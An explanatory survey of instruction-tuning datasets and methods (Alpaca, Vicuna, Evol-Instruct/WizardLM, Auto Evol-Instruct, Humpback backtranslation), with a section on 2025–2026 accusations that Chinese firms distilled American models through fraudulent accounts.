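Researchers were also still training on the Alpaca data in 2026. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) teaches models to obey a developer's written rules, and first fine-tunes them on about 4,000 Alpaca examples to establish general instruction-following. The starting models, such as Qwen3-8B, could already follow instructions, so it's hard to see what answers from text-davinci-003 could add. The data does suit the experiment in one way, because it contains only harmless requests and no examples written to teach safety, and so is unlikely to be the source of any improvement in obeying the rules.

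### Vicuna and Alpaca-GPT4

Alpaca's tasks and answers both came from one model. Two datasets that followed within weeks each changed something about this.

For Vicuna, LMSYS used requests from real people. It collected about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on ShareGPT, removed some that were inappropriate or of low quality, and split the longest into pieces. These conversations often have several requests, each depending on what came before, while every Alpaca example has only one. LMSYS computed the training loss only on ChatGPT's side of the conversation and raised the length limit from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048.

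The answers cost LMSYS nothing, because ShareGPT's users had already obtained them. Training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them cost about $300. LMSYS released the model but not the conversations. It describes Vicuna's answers as more detailed and better structured than Alpaca's, and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred them on more than 90% of 80 questions. The comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement, because Vicuna's training data differed from Alpaca's in several ways: it had different requests, answers from a different teacher model, and much longer examples.

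Alpaca-GPT4 allows a cleaner comparison because Peng and colleagues kept Alpaca's instructions and had GPT-4, a much stronger model, write the answers. If the same student model is trained on each dataset, any difference in the results must come from the answers. Accuracy may not be the cause, since GPT-4's answers also differ in style and level of detail.

*FLASK* (2023), which rates models on separate skills, includes this comparison for LLaMA 13B. The student trained on GPT-4's answers did better on every skill than the one trained on text-davinci-003's answers, but worse on every skill than GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4 is stronger than GPT-3.5. The researchers conclude that better answers help but are not enough, and that a better base model might help more. The experiment used only one size of student and about 52,000 tasks, so far more data from the same teacher might still have narrowed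 the gap.

### Permission to train on a competitor's outputs

Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research because they considered it too unsafe for general use, LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop models that compete with OpenAI. LMSYS also limited its demo to non-commercial use and cited OpenAI's terms, although it had taken ChatGPT's answers from a public website.

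Such terms are still in force. A November 2026 Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reports that OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, does the same unless it has given permission. Reuters also notes that distillation itself is not illegal. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 have mostly been about how companies got access to the teacher model, and on what scale.

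In 2025 OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model had astonished the industry, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI gave no detailed explanation at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, Just Security reports.

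Anthropic made more specific claims that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not offer commercially in China. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the main figures from a further report that followed in September. All the numbers below come from Anthropic.

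| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million, from May to July 2026 | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12 million, in 14 days of July 2026 | September 2026 |

DeepSeek's first figure is only about three times the number of examples in Alpaca. Alibaba's is roughly 2,900 times that number.

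The alleged methods went beyond collecting answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished response, which would give a student model the reasoning as well as the result. Other prompts had Claude grade responses against a list of criteria, and those grades could guide a student's reinforcement learning. The September report also alleged that Moonshot had quietly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers.

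Anthropic attributed the earlier campaigns to the three companies through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check most of this, because the logs belong to Anthropic. The number of exchanges also doesn't establish how many a company used for training.

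In response, Anthropic built classifiers to detect suspicious patterns, shared what it found with other developers and tightened checks on the kinds of account most often abused. It is also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers.

The US government took up the accusations over the summer. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Gokce, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*, 2026). In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies advised American developers to subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers. This could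 work, since a student model learns bad answers as readily as good ones, but honest customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers.

The advisory's dates conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek took data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They also date R1 to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list can't be right as written.

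China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral and common technique and accused Washington of a double standard, according to the translation in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also said that some American companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and that developers routinely use it on their own models. The ministry therefore left the more specific charge, about fraudulent accounts, largely unanswered.

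The companies have said less. When Anthropic first accused Alibaba, in a letter that became public in June, Alibaba did not respond to questions from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

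Two papers openly describe distilling American models, but neither shows that anyone ran a covert campaign. In the first, from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model, according to The Straits Times. The second, by Alibaba researchers in 2025, describes training smaller Qwen models with material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

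People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Alpaca-GPT4 result fits the second view, though a small student model trained on 52,000 examples is weak evidence of what 151 million exchanges could do. One of Reuters' sources said Chinese developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of training data.

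## Evol-Instruct: rewriting instructions to make them harder

Alpaca's instructions are mostly short and easy. Five people rated the difficulty of sampled instructions from 1 to 10, and Alpaca's averaged 3.15, compared with 4.55 for requests that ChatGPT users had shared on ShareGPT. Xu, Sun and colleagues, who report these ratings in *WizardLM* (2024), argue that people are not a good source of hard instructions either, because writing them is tiring. The team, mostly at Microsoft, released an alternative called Evol-Instruct in April 2023. A language model makes an existing instruction slightly harder, then does the same to the result for several rounds.

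### Six rewriting prompts

In each round, a program picks one of six prompts at random for every instruction. Five of the prompts make the instruction harder, and the sixth replaces it. The examples in this table are invented, and all start from "Suggest a recipe for soup".

| Operation | What the prompt asks for | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Add constraints | One more requirement | Suggest a recipe for soup that takes under 30 minutes |
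| Deepening | A deeper or broader question | Suggest a recipe for soup and explain what each ingredient does |
| Concretizing | Specific concepts in place of general ones | Suggest a recipe for Hungarian goulash soup |
| Increased reasoning steps | An explicit need for several steps of reasoning | Suggest a recipe for soup and work out the quantities and cost for seven people |
| Complicating input | Data for the task to work on, such as code or a database table | Suggest a recipe for soup using only the items in this table |
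| In-breadth evolving | A new, rarer instruction in the same domain, about as long and difficult | Explain how to clear a cloudy broth with egg whites |

For deepening, Xu and colleagues prompt a language model to make an instruction "a bit harder" for systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, but still possible for people to understand and answer. The rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words. They kept the steps small because they expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to make the student generalise worse.

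With six equally likely prompts, an instruction has about a 48% chance of going through four rounds without being replaced by a new one. Slightly over half of the final instructions would therefore descend from a task that ChatGPT invented during those rounds.

ChatGPT (the model gpt-3.5-turbo) did the rewriting and then answered each new instruction. The program discards a rewrite in any of four cases:

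- ChatGPT judges that the old and new instructions have the same requirements and the same depth and breadth.
- The answer contains the word "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words, which often means that ChatGPT struggled with the request.
- The answer has nothing in it but punctuation and very common words such as "the".
- The new instruction contains phrases copied from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

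When a rewrite fails, the earlier version goes back into the pool for another try in the next round.

### From a simple sum to an impossible question

Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with rewrites of "1+1=?". Suppose the first round replaces it with one of their examples, "What is the speed of light in a vacuum?" This question isn't about arithmetic, though the prompt specifies the same domain. A second round that requires more reasoning could produce another of their examples, "How many times faster is light than sound in a vacuum?" A third round might add a constraint, such as an answer to three significant figures.

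The instruction is now impossible to answer, because sound does not travel through a vacuum. It could still pass all four filters, because it differs from the previous version and ChatGPT could easily write a fluent reply using the speed of sound in air. A student model trained on that reply would learn to accept the false premise.

Some of their other rewrites are also odd. In one, someone who has an apple receives "another banana". In another, Python code picks a random whole number from 1 to 10 and the instruction asks for the value of a formula that uses it, so there is no single answer. The filters look for signs that ChatGPT failed to rewrite or answer an instruction, but they don't check whether the instruction makes sense or the answer is right. They also seem to have removed few examples. The 52,000 Alpaca instructions and four rounds of rewrites could produce at most 260,000 examples,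 and Xu and colleagues ended up with about 250,000.

### WizardLM against Alpaca and Vicuna

The team drew 70,000 examples at random from the full set of 250,000, which includes the originals, to match the size of Vicuna's dataset. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on this sample to produce WizardLM. Building the full set took about 624,000 requests to ChatGPT.

The human evaluation used a new test set, WizardEval, with 218 instructions collected from sites such as GitHub, Reddit and ShareGPT and covering 29 skills. Ten recruited annotators ranked the answers of WizardLM, Alpaca, Vicuna and ChatGPT without knowing which model had written which. They preferred WizardLM to both Alpaca and Vicuna, and agreed with one another fairly well (every kappa was above 0.6).

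The automatic tests included GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. GPT-4 judged the answers on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and WizardEval. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and ChatGPT's score on WizardEval is fixed at 100.

| Model | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | WizardEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 13B, retrained | 33.3 | 4.78 | 76.6 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
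| Vicuna 13B | 70.4 | 6.21 | 86.9 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| WizardLM 13B | 75.3 | 6.35 | 89.1 | 37.2 | 24.0 |
| WizardLM 13B, rewritten from ShareGPT | 86.3 | 6.76 | 99.3 | 31.5 | 25.0 |
| ChatGPT | 89.4 | 7.94 | 100 | 80.8 | 48.1 |

The comparison with Alpaca controls well for which model wrote the answers. Xu and colleagues expanded Alpaca's data to 70,000 instructions, replaced text-davinci-003's answers with ChatGPT's, and retrained Alpaca from LLaMA 13B. The big differences between Alpaca and WizardLM therefore come mostly from the instructions and from the kind of answer ChatGPT gives to harder ones.

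The claim that evolved instructions beat human-written ones depends on the comparison with Vicuna, which is less controlled. The answers in Vicuna's training data also came from ChatGPT, but from whatever version its users had at the time, and some ShareGPT conversations were with GPT-4. Many of the conversations also had several turns. WizardLM's lead over Vicuna is small when GPT-4 judges, and Vicuna scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA (52.7 against 50.6), which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

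Xu and colleagues also trained LLaMA 13B on 70,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, and the model scored only 13.7 on AlpacaEval. But the answers in that collection are mostly the short ones typical of research datasets, so the result can't show that the human-written instructions caused the low score.

In the fourth row of the table, the team started from the ShareGPT requests instead of Alpaca's instructions. The resulting model beat both Vicuna and the original WizardLM on every test except GSM8K, where it fell behind WizardLM. Subject matter probably explains the exception, since ChatGPT classed 11.8% of a sample of Alpaca's instructions as maths but only 4.3% of ShareGPT's. So rewriting helped, and it helped most when people had written the starting instructions.

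That same row is a reason to be cautious about the scores GPT-4 gives. The model is practically level with ChatGPT on WizardEval, but it solved only 31.5% of the GSM8K problems, while ChatGPT solved 80.8%.

Training on all 250,000 examples raised WizardLM's average over nine benchmarks only from 59.0 to 60.3. Using Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat instead of ChatGPT to rewrite the instructions lowered the average to 56.3, still above Vicuna's 54.6.

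### The preprint's claim about ChatGPT

The preprint version of *WizardLM* (2023) reports that its model, with LLaMA 7B as the student, reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's performance on 17 of 29 skills, with GPT-4 as the judge. It also reports that human annotators preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's on the most complex instructions, which would be remarkable for a model trained on ChatGPT's answers. GPT-4's judgments on the hard instructions differed from the annotators'.

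The 90% figure is a ratio of scores that GPT-4 assigned, and the test had only 218 instructions for 29 skills, or between seven and eight per skill on average. WizardLM's overall average was 78% of ChatGPT's. If that average gives each skill equal weight, WizardLM averaged at most about 61% on the other 12 skills.

The version published at ICLR 2024, which has the larger student model and the wider set of benchmarks, omits both claims. But the preprint (Xu, 2023) was last revised in May 2025, and its online abstract still includes the figure of 17 skills.

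### Auto Evol-Instruct: a model writes the rewriting prompt

Evol-Instruct needs new prompts for each kind of task. For example, a limit on running time makes a programming problem harder but doesn't apply to a conversation. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, had a model design the prompts instead. They start with a general prompt that has the rewriting model list ways to make the instruction harder, plan how to combine several of them, carry out the plan by adding 10 to 20 words, and check the result for anything unreasonable.

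A second model, the optimiser, then improves this prompt in a loop:

1. The rewriting model applies the current prompt to a small batch of instructions for several rounds.
2. The optimiser reads the successive versions and describes what went wrong, for example that an instruction did not become more complex.
3. The optimiser revises the prompt to fix the problem, here by adding a rule that complexity must increase. It repeats its analysis and revision several times in parallel, which gives several candidate prompts.
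4. The rewriting model uses each candidate on a separate development set of instructions and answers the results. The program keeps the candidate with the lowest failure rate.

The loop ends when the failure rate stops falling or after a set number of steps. It uses only about 2,000 instructions, and the final prompt then rewrites the whole dataset. For one candidate prompt, the failure rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r \in R} F(r)$$

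where $D$ is the development set, $|D|$ is the number of instructions in it, and $R$ is the set of answers to the rewritten versions. $F(r)$ is 1 if the answer $r$ shows signs of failure and 0 if it does not. If 6 of 50 answers show such signs, the failure rate is 0.12.

The signs of a failed rewrite are again surface features of the answer. If the answer begins with "Sure" and ends with a question mark, the rewritten instruction was probably too vague. An answer containing "Please provide" suggests that the rewrite lost necessary information.

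Zeng and colleagues define the best prompt as the one whose data produces the best student, but the loop never trains a student. It minimises visible failures, which very cautious rewriting could also achieve. This may partly explain why too much optimisation reduced students' accuracy on GSM8K, which rose at first but dropped quickly after 12 steps. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the prompt had accumulated superfluous content.

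The main experiments used GPT-4 for both roles. The seed data was 10,000 ShareGPT conversations for general instructions, the roughly 7,000 GSM8K training problems for maths, and 20,000 Code Alpaca examples for programming. The student models below are Mistral-7B and, for HumanEval, a 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama.

| Training data | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
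| Seed data | 6.88 | 84.1 | 56.9 | 57.9 |
| Evol-Instruct | 6.80 | 86.7 | 63.2 | 61.6 |
| Auto Evol-Instruct | 7.51 | 84.4 | 70.7 | 65.9 |

Part of the gain over the seed data comes from GPT-4's new answers rather than the rewritten instructions. The comparison between the two rewriting methods is fairer because GPT-4 wrote the answers for both. The automatic prompts did better on three of the four tests, and on all four with larger student models. The HumanEval difference in the table is only seven problems, while the GSM8K difference is about 100.

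Switching to a stronger model also helped more with the optimised prompts. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 for rewriting and answering the instructions, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 1.8 points with the hand-written prompts and by 6.3 points with the optimised ones.

Zeng and colleagues describe the framework as needing no human effort. People still wrote the starting prompt and the failure rules, however, and the starting prompt matters. From a deliberately crude one, the loop raised GSM8K accuracy from 59.4% to 62.7%, which is only where the good starting prompt had been before any optimisation. (GPT-3.5 did the rewriting in this experiment.)

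Automatic rewriting can also spoil a sound problem. Zeng and colleagues examined 200 GSM8K problems rewritten with the unoptimised starting prompt and found irrelevant details, contradictions with the original set-up and unrealistic calculations.

### Does difficulty make better students?

Xu and colleagues trained a separate student model on each round's data, about 52,000 examples, and the models' average scores rose from one round to the next. Human ratings of difficulty also rose, from 3.15 for Alpaca's instructions to 5.51 after one round and 6.82 after four. These results fit the idea that harder instructions make better students, but each round also changed the topics and brought new, probably longer answers, which could also have raised the scores.

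*A Preliminary Study of the Intrinsic Relationship between Complexity and Alignment* (2023) keeps the tasks more constant. GPT-4 turned each of 1,000 Alpaca instructions into a tree of its parts, added three, six or ten nouns or verbs to the tree, and wrote a new instruction from the result. Students did better the more words GPT-4 added. GPT-4 also answered the new instructions, so here too the answers changed along with the difficulty.

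Later work also aimed to make instructions harder. *TAG-INSTRUCT* (2025) criticises rewriting by prompt for giving poor control over difficulty. It instead reduces an instruction to a set of tags, adds tags step by step, and generates a harder instruction from the larger set. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) compares samples of 10,000 instructions from several generated datasets and rates its own among the most complex, though this comparison doesn't measure what a student model learns from the instructions.

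In *Self-Foveate* (2025), three base models did best after training on its instructions, which were harder than those from rival methods. Training on some of the rival data made Qwen2.5-7B worse than it was without fine-tuning. However, the method was designed to make instructions more varied as well as harder, so the gains can't be attributed to difficulty alone.

Experiments that sort existing examples by difficulty avoid some of these problems, and their results are less favourable to hard data. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the examples in six datasets by how thousands of language models had done on them. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved results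 across the full range of difficulty, and the researchers recommend training on a mixture.

Training on hard examples can worsen performance on data unlike the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studied models that process images as well as text. Supervised fine-tuning on only the hard part of ImageNet, a photo collection, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on similar pictures by 7.08%, but performance fell by 14.07% on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Training on examples of medium difficulty improved accuracy on similar pictures and preserved or slightly improved performance on ImageNet-R.

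*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a contrasting result. It trained five models, each on problems from one of five difficulty levels, and the models trained on the two hardest levels did best on a test with equal numbers of problems from every level. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, though, which may explain the difference. A method such as GRPO gets no training signal from problems the student always fails, so training automatically concentrates on those it can sometimes solve. Supervised fine-tuning has no such safeguard against problems far too hard for the student.

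Developers still rewrite tasks to make them harder, now for agents that use software tools. In *DataPraxis* (2026), data-analysis tasks that had gone through more rounds of evolution required more tool use and were harder for the model to solve. The choice of teacher still mattered. When each student was trained on 5,000 demonstrations from its teacher, GLM-5.2's student scored 3.71 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's on the hard part of the DABStep benchmark and 6.10 points higher on the JobBench benchmark. On DABStep's easy tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's student had the highest score of any student.

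## Instruction backtranslation: writing instructions for existing human text

Self-Instruct, Alpaca and WizardLM all used training responses written by a language model, including its mistakes. The web has much text written by people that would be a good response to some request, but nobody has written the request. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (August 2023), Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta used LLaMA to write these missing requests. They named the resulting model Humpback.

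### An idea from machine translation

A translation system learns from pairs of sentences, each pair giving the same content in two languages. Such pairs are scarce, but text in a single language is plentiful. In 2015, Rico Sennrich and colleagues showed how to make new pairs from single-language text. To improve an English-to-German system, for example, a developer trains a second system to translate German into English, runs it on German text, and adds the resulting pairs to the training data. The English input may be clumsy, but people wrote the German sentences that the main system learns to produce.

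Li and colleagues gave responses the role of the German and instructions the role of the English. Their seed set was 3,200 demonstrations from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by people. They took only the first exchange of each conversation, in English, with a response that human reviewers had given the top rank. From these they trained a backward model, which predicts an instruction $x$ from a response $y$. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*, write its loss essentially as

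$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{back}} = -\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\log p(x \mid y)$$

where $S$ is the seed set. This is the ordinary SFT loss with the two sides exchanged, so the model reads the response and practises writing the request. The team also fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA on the same seeds in the usual direction, $p(y \mid x)$. This forward model, called $M_0$, later scored the new examples.

### One web passage, step by step

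The text came from ClueWeb, a large crawl of web pages. A program cut the pages into segments, each with the text under one heading, and kept those between 600 and 3,000 characters long. It dropped segments with repeated sentences and those whose heading was empty, all in capitals or navigation text such as "quick link".

One surviving passage about diamonds opens with the round old European cut, the favourite for engagement rings in the Art Deco era, and then describes the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts under separate headings. The backward model wrote the instruction "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." This fits the passage fairly well, but the sections under the headings are three short histories rather than a list, and the paragraph on the emerald cut doesn't connect it to the period. Li and colleagues call this step of generating instructions self-augmentation.

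In the next step, self-curation, $M_0$ rates each pair of instruction and passage from 1 to 5 and gives a brief reason. A score of 1 is for text that is incomplete, off-topic or promotional, and 2 is for an answer that covers most of the request but not directly. A helpful text that reads like an excerpt from a blog or web page gets 3. Scores of 4 and 5 are for answers that seem to come from an AI assistant, with 5 for a perfect one. Li and colleagues don't print the diamond passage's score, but on a strict reading of the scale it would get 3, because it is an excerpt from a web page. Every other candidate is also a web excerpt, so the top scores go to human writing that sounds like an AI assistant.

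If the passage scores high enough, it becomes a demonstration, with the instruction as the prompt and the passage as the response. The program also tags web examples with the sentence "Answer with knowledge from web search." and seed examples with "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." Translation researchers had already tagged machine-made pairs in a similar way.

The team then fine-tuned LLaMA on the seeds and the selected examples to get a better model, $M_1$, which scored all the candidates again. Training on the second selection produced $M_2$, the final Humpback model. The second round changed which examples were kept but did not rewrite their instructions.

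| Data after the second round | Examples | Average instruction (characters) | Average response (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed set | 3,200 | 148 | 1,072 |
| All candidates | 502,133 | 352 | 1,722 |
| Score of 4 or more | 195,043 | 206 | 1,985 |
| Score of 4.5 or more | 41,821 | 115 | 1,663 |

### The value of a poor filter

Li and colleagues found that without the scoring step, training LLaMA 7B on more candidates did not make it better at following instructions, and in some runs made it worse. When they kept only high-scoring candidates, the model improved steadily as they added data, and the smaller, stricter selection gave better results than the larger one.

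Training on curated web data alone still did no better than training on the human seed data alone. The large gain came from training on both. The researchers attribute this to the seeds showing what an assistant's answer looks like and the web passages adding variety.

The filter worked surprisingly well, given that $M_0$ and $M_1$ rated candidates inaccurately. One of the researchers labelled 250 candidates by hand and considered 20% of them good.

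| Scorer | Share of its picks that were good | Share of the good examples it found | Win rate after training on 100 of its picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_0$ | 44% | 9% | 35.7% |
| $M_1$ | 52% | 44% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 41.0% |

Nearly half of the examples $M_1$ selected were bad, but only 20% of a random selection would have been good, so the filter more than doubled the proportion of good examples. With half a million candidates, it hardly matters that $M_1$ missed many good ones. The win rates are against text-davinci-003, with a standard error of about three points each. They rise in the expected order, but the gap between $M_0$ and $M_1$ could easily be due to chance.

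The tags also seem to have helped. A model trained without them won 60.0% of comparisons. A model trained with them won 62.7% when its prompt had no tag or only the assistant tag, and 66.5% when its prompt had both tags, a combination that never occurred in training. These figures also have standard errors of about three points. On 30 sensitive prompts, the model tended to give safer answers with the assistant tag.

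### How fast each dataset pays off

To compare Humpback's data with other datasets, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on increasing amounts of each, up to 51,200 examples, and fitted the win rate against text-davinci-003 with

$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

Here $w$ is the win rate in percent, $N$ is the number of examples, $C$ is a constant that sets the height of the curve, and $\alpha$ is the curve's slope. Each doubling of the data adds the same number of points to the win rate, and that number is larger for datasets with a larger $\alpha$.

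| Dataset | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Humpback (seeds and curated web data) | 6.95 |
| WizardLM | 5.69 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 5.40 |
| Vicuna | 4.53 |
| Open Assistant | 4.43 |
| LIMA | 2.86 |
| Alpaca | 1.99 |
| FLAN v2 | 0.22 |

The formula has no stated base for its logarithm, so the absolute size of these numbers is hard to interpret. Base 2 can't be right, because each doubling of Humpback's data would then add 6.95 points. The 7B model that won 37.7% of comparisons after 100 examples would win about 99% after 45,000, when even the 65B Humpback won only 84%. A doubling would add 4.8 points with natural logarithms and 2.1 with base 10. Whatever the base, Humpback's slope is about 1.6 times Open Assistant's, 2.4 times LIMA's and 3.5 times Alpaca's.

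A dataset that starts badly has more room to improve, so a steep slope doesn't necessarily mean a good model. LIMA's slope is also uncertain, because the dataset has only 1,000 examples, which researchers selected or wrote by hand, and only two of the sizes in the experiment, 100 and 800, fit within that limit. There is better evidence that Humpback's curve was still rising at about 40,000 examples, for both the 7B and the 65B model. Li and colleagues contrast this with the claim that a few thousand good examples are enough.

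### Humpback against other models

On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, Humpback 65B won 83.71% of comparisons with text-davinci-003. LIMA 65B won 62.70%, and Guanaco 65B, which was trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples, won 71.80%. The comparison is fair because all three are LLaMA models of the same size, and none was trained on responses from a stronger model. WizardLM, a distilled model with only 13 billion parameters, did better than Humpback 65B, winning 86.32%. A version of Humpback built on Llama 2 70B won 87.94%, but Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 70B, which was trained with 1.4 million human-annotated examples, won 92.66%.

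People also compared responses side by side, with the option of choosing neither. They preferred Humpback to LIMA, Guanaco, Falcon-Instruct, text-davinci-003 and Anthropic's Claude. The result for Claude is surprising because its 88.39% win rate on AlpacaEval was higher than that of any Humpback model. The judges were 29 crowdworkers chosen from 1,000 applicants, and the team kept only those who agreed with its researchers more than 85% of the time in a screening test. This screening probably removed careless workers, but it also favoured people who shared the researchers' taste.

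On multiple-choice benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt, most scores rose and some fell.

| Benchmark | LLaMA 33B | Humpback 33B | LLaMA 65B | Humpback 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA | 50.2 | 53.4 | 52.3 | 60.4 |
| PIQA | 82.2 | 74.5 | 82.8 | 78.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.0 | 84.4 | 78.9 | 88.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.8 | 68.5 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 58.6 | 46.4 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| MMLU | 49.5 | 55.4 | 54.8 | 59.0 |

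Scores on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, fell at both model sizes. Scores on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, fell by 12 points at 33B, although Li and colleagues list it among the improvements. The gain on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, may not reflect new knowledge, because plain LLaMA 65B scored 63.4 with five worked examples in its prompt, higher than Humpback scored with none.

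Adding the web data improved the results on 41 of 251 test prompts on which the seed-only model had failed to beat text-davinci-003. One of the published improvements is a problem that asks for Jeff's speed when he jogs twice around a three-mile course in 45 minutes. The seed-only model counted one lap and answered 4 miles per hour. With the web data, the model correctly calculated the distance as six miles, but divided wrongly and answered 13.33 instead of 8.

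### "Self-alignment" with other people's writing

The word "self-alignment" in the title is accurate in one respect, because the method is self-training. LLaMA wrote the instructions and chose among them, and no stronger model wrote or selected anything.

However, Humpback mostly learned to imitate human writing. The training loss covers only the response, and people wrote every response, both in the seeds and on the web. Humpback also used the seeds to train the backward model to write requests and to train $M_0$ to score. *Self-Foveate*, the 2025 method for generating harder instructions from text, lists Humpback as needing human annotation. Since curated web data alone did not beat the seeds, it is hard to argue that the model aligned itself. A more modest description is that adding 41,821 pieces of human writing made 3,200 human demonstrations much more effective.

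Four months earlier, *LongForm* (Köksal and colleagues, 2023) had also used human documents as responses, but it had OpenAI's InstructGPT write the instructions. Li and colleagues therefore class it as distillation, and they say it lacks a curation step. It is a weak kind of distillation, though, because InstructGPT wrote only the prompts, and a model trained on LongForm learns to imitate the human-written documents.

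*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, soon extended self-scoring to text written by the model itself. The model wrote several responses to each new prompt and scored them out of five. Training then made the best response more likely relative to the worst, and the improved model repeated the process. A scoring error in Humpback lets a mediocre web page into the training data, but here the scores determine which of the model's own habits training strengthens, so a mistaken preference can grow from round to round.

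### Rewriting the human text

Web pages make awkward answers because they contain digressions and advertisements, and their tone doesn't suit an assistant. Self-curation deals with this by discarding more than 90% of them. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) edited the pages instead. They used the same seeds and backward step, but took documents from Dolma, an open collection, because ClueWeb requires paid access. Llama-2-70B-chat then rewrote each document as a better response to its instruction.

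One instruction is a question about when the Chicago Symphony Orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe, and whether it made recordings there. The web page has the answer (November 1990, two recordings) below unrelated congratulations to the conductor Bernard Haitink. The rewritten response puts the tour and recordings first but still ends with the congratulations. When Llama-2-70B-chat answered without the page, it dated the tour to 1971 and made up a Grammy-winning recording.

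Nguyen and colleagues tested the approach by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B. The first win rate below is against text-davinci-003, and the second is against the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training data | Examples | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback's filtered web data | 41,800 | 88.18 | 15.93 |
| Dolma, filtered | 51,200 | 87.42 | 16.71 |
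| Dolma, rewritten | 51,200 | 90.52 | 17.44 |
| Dolma, filtered and rewritten | 51,200 | 91.74 | 16.68 |
| ShareGPT | 51,200 | 88.56 | 18.42 |
| Dolma, filtered and rewritten | 25,600 | 90.22 | 17.90 |
| Same instructions, answered without the page | 25,600 | 87.58 | 17.80 |

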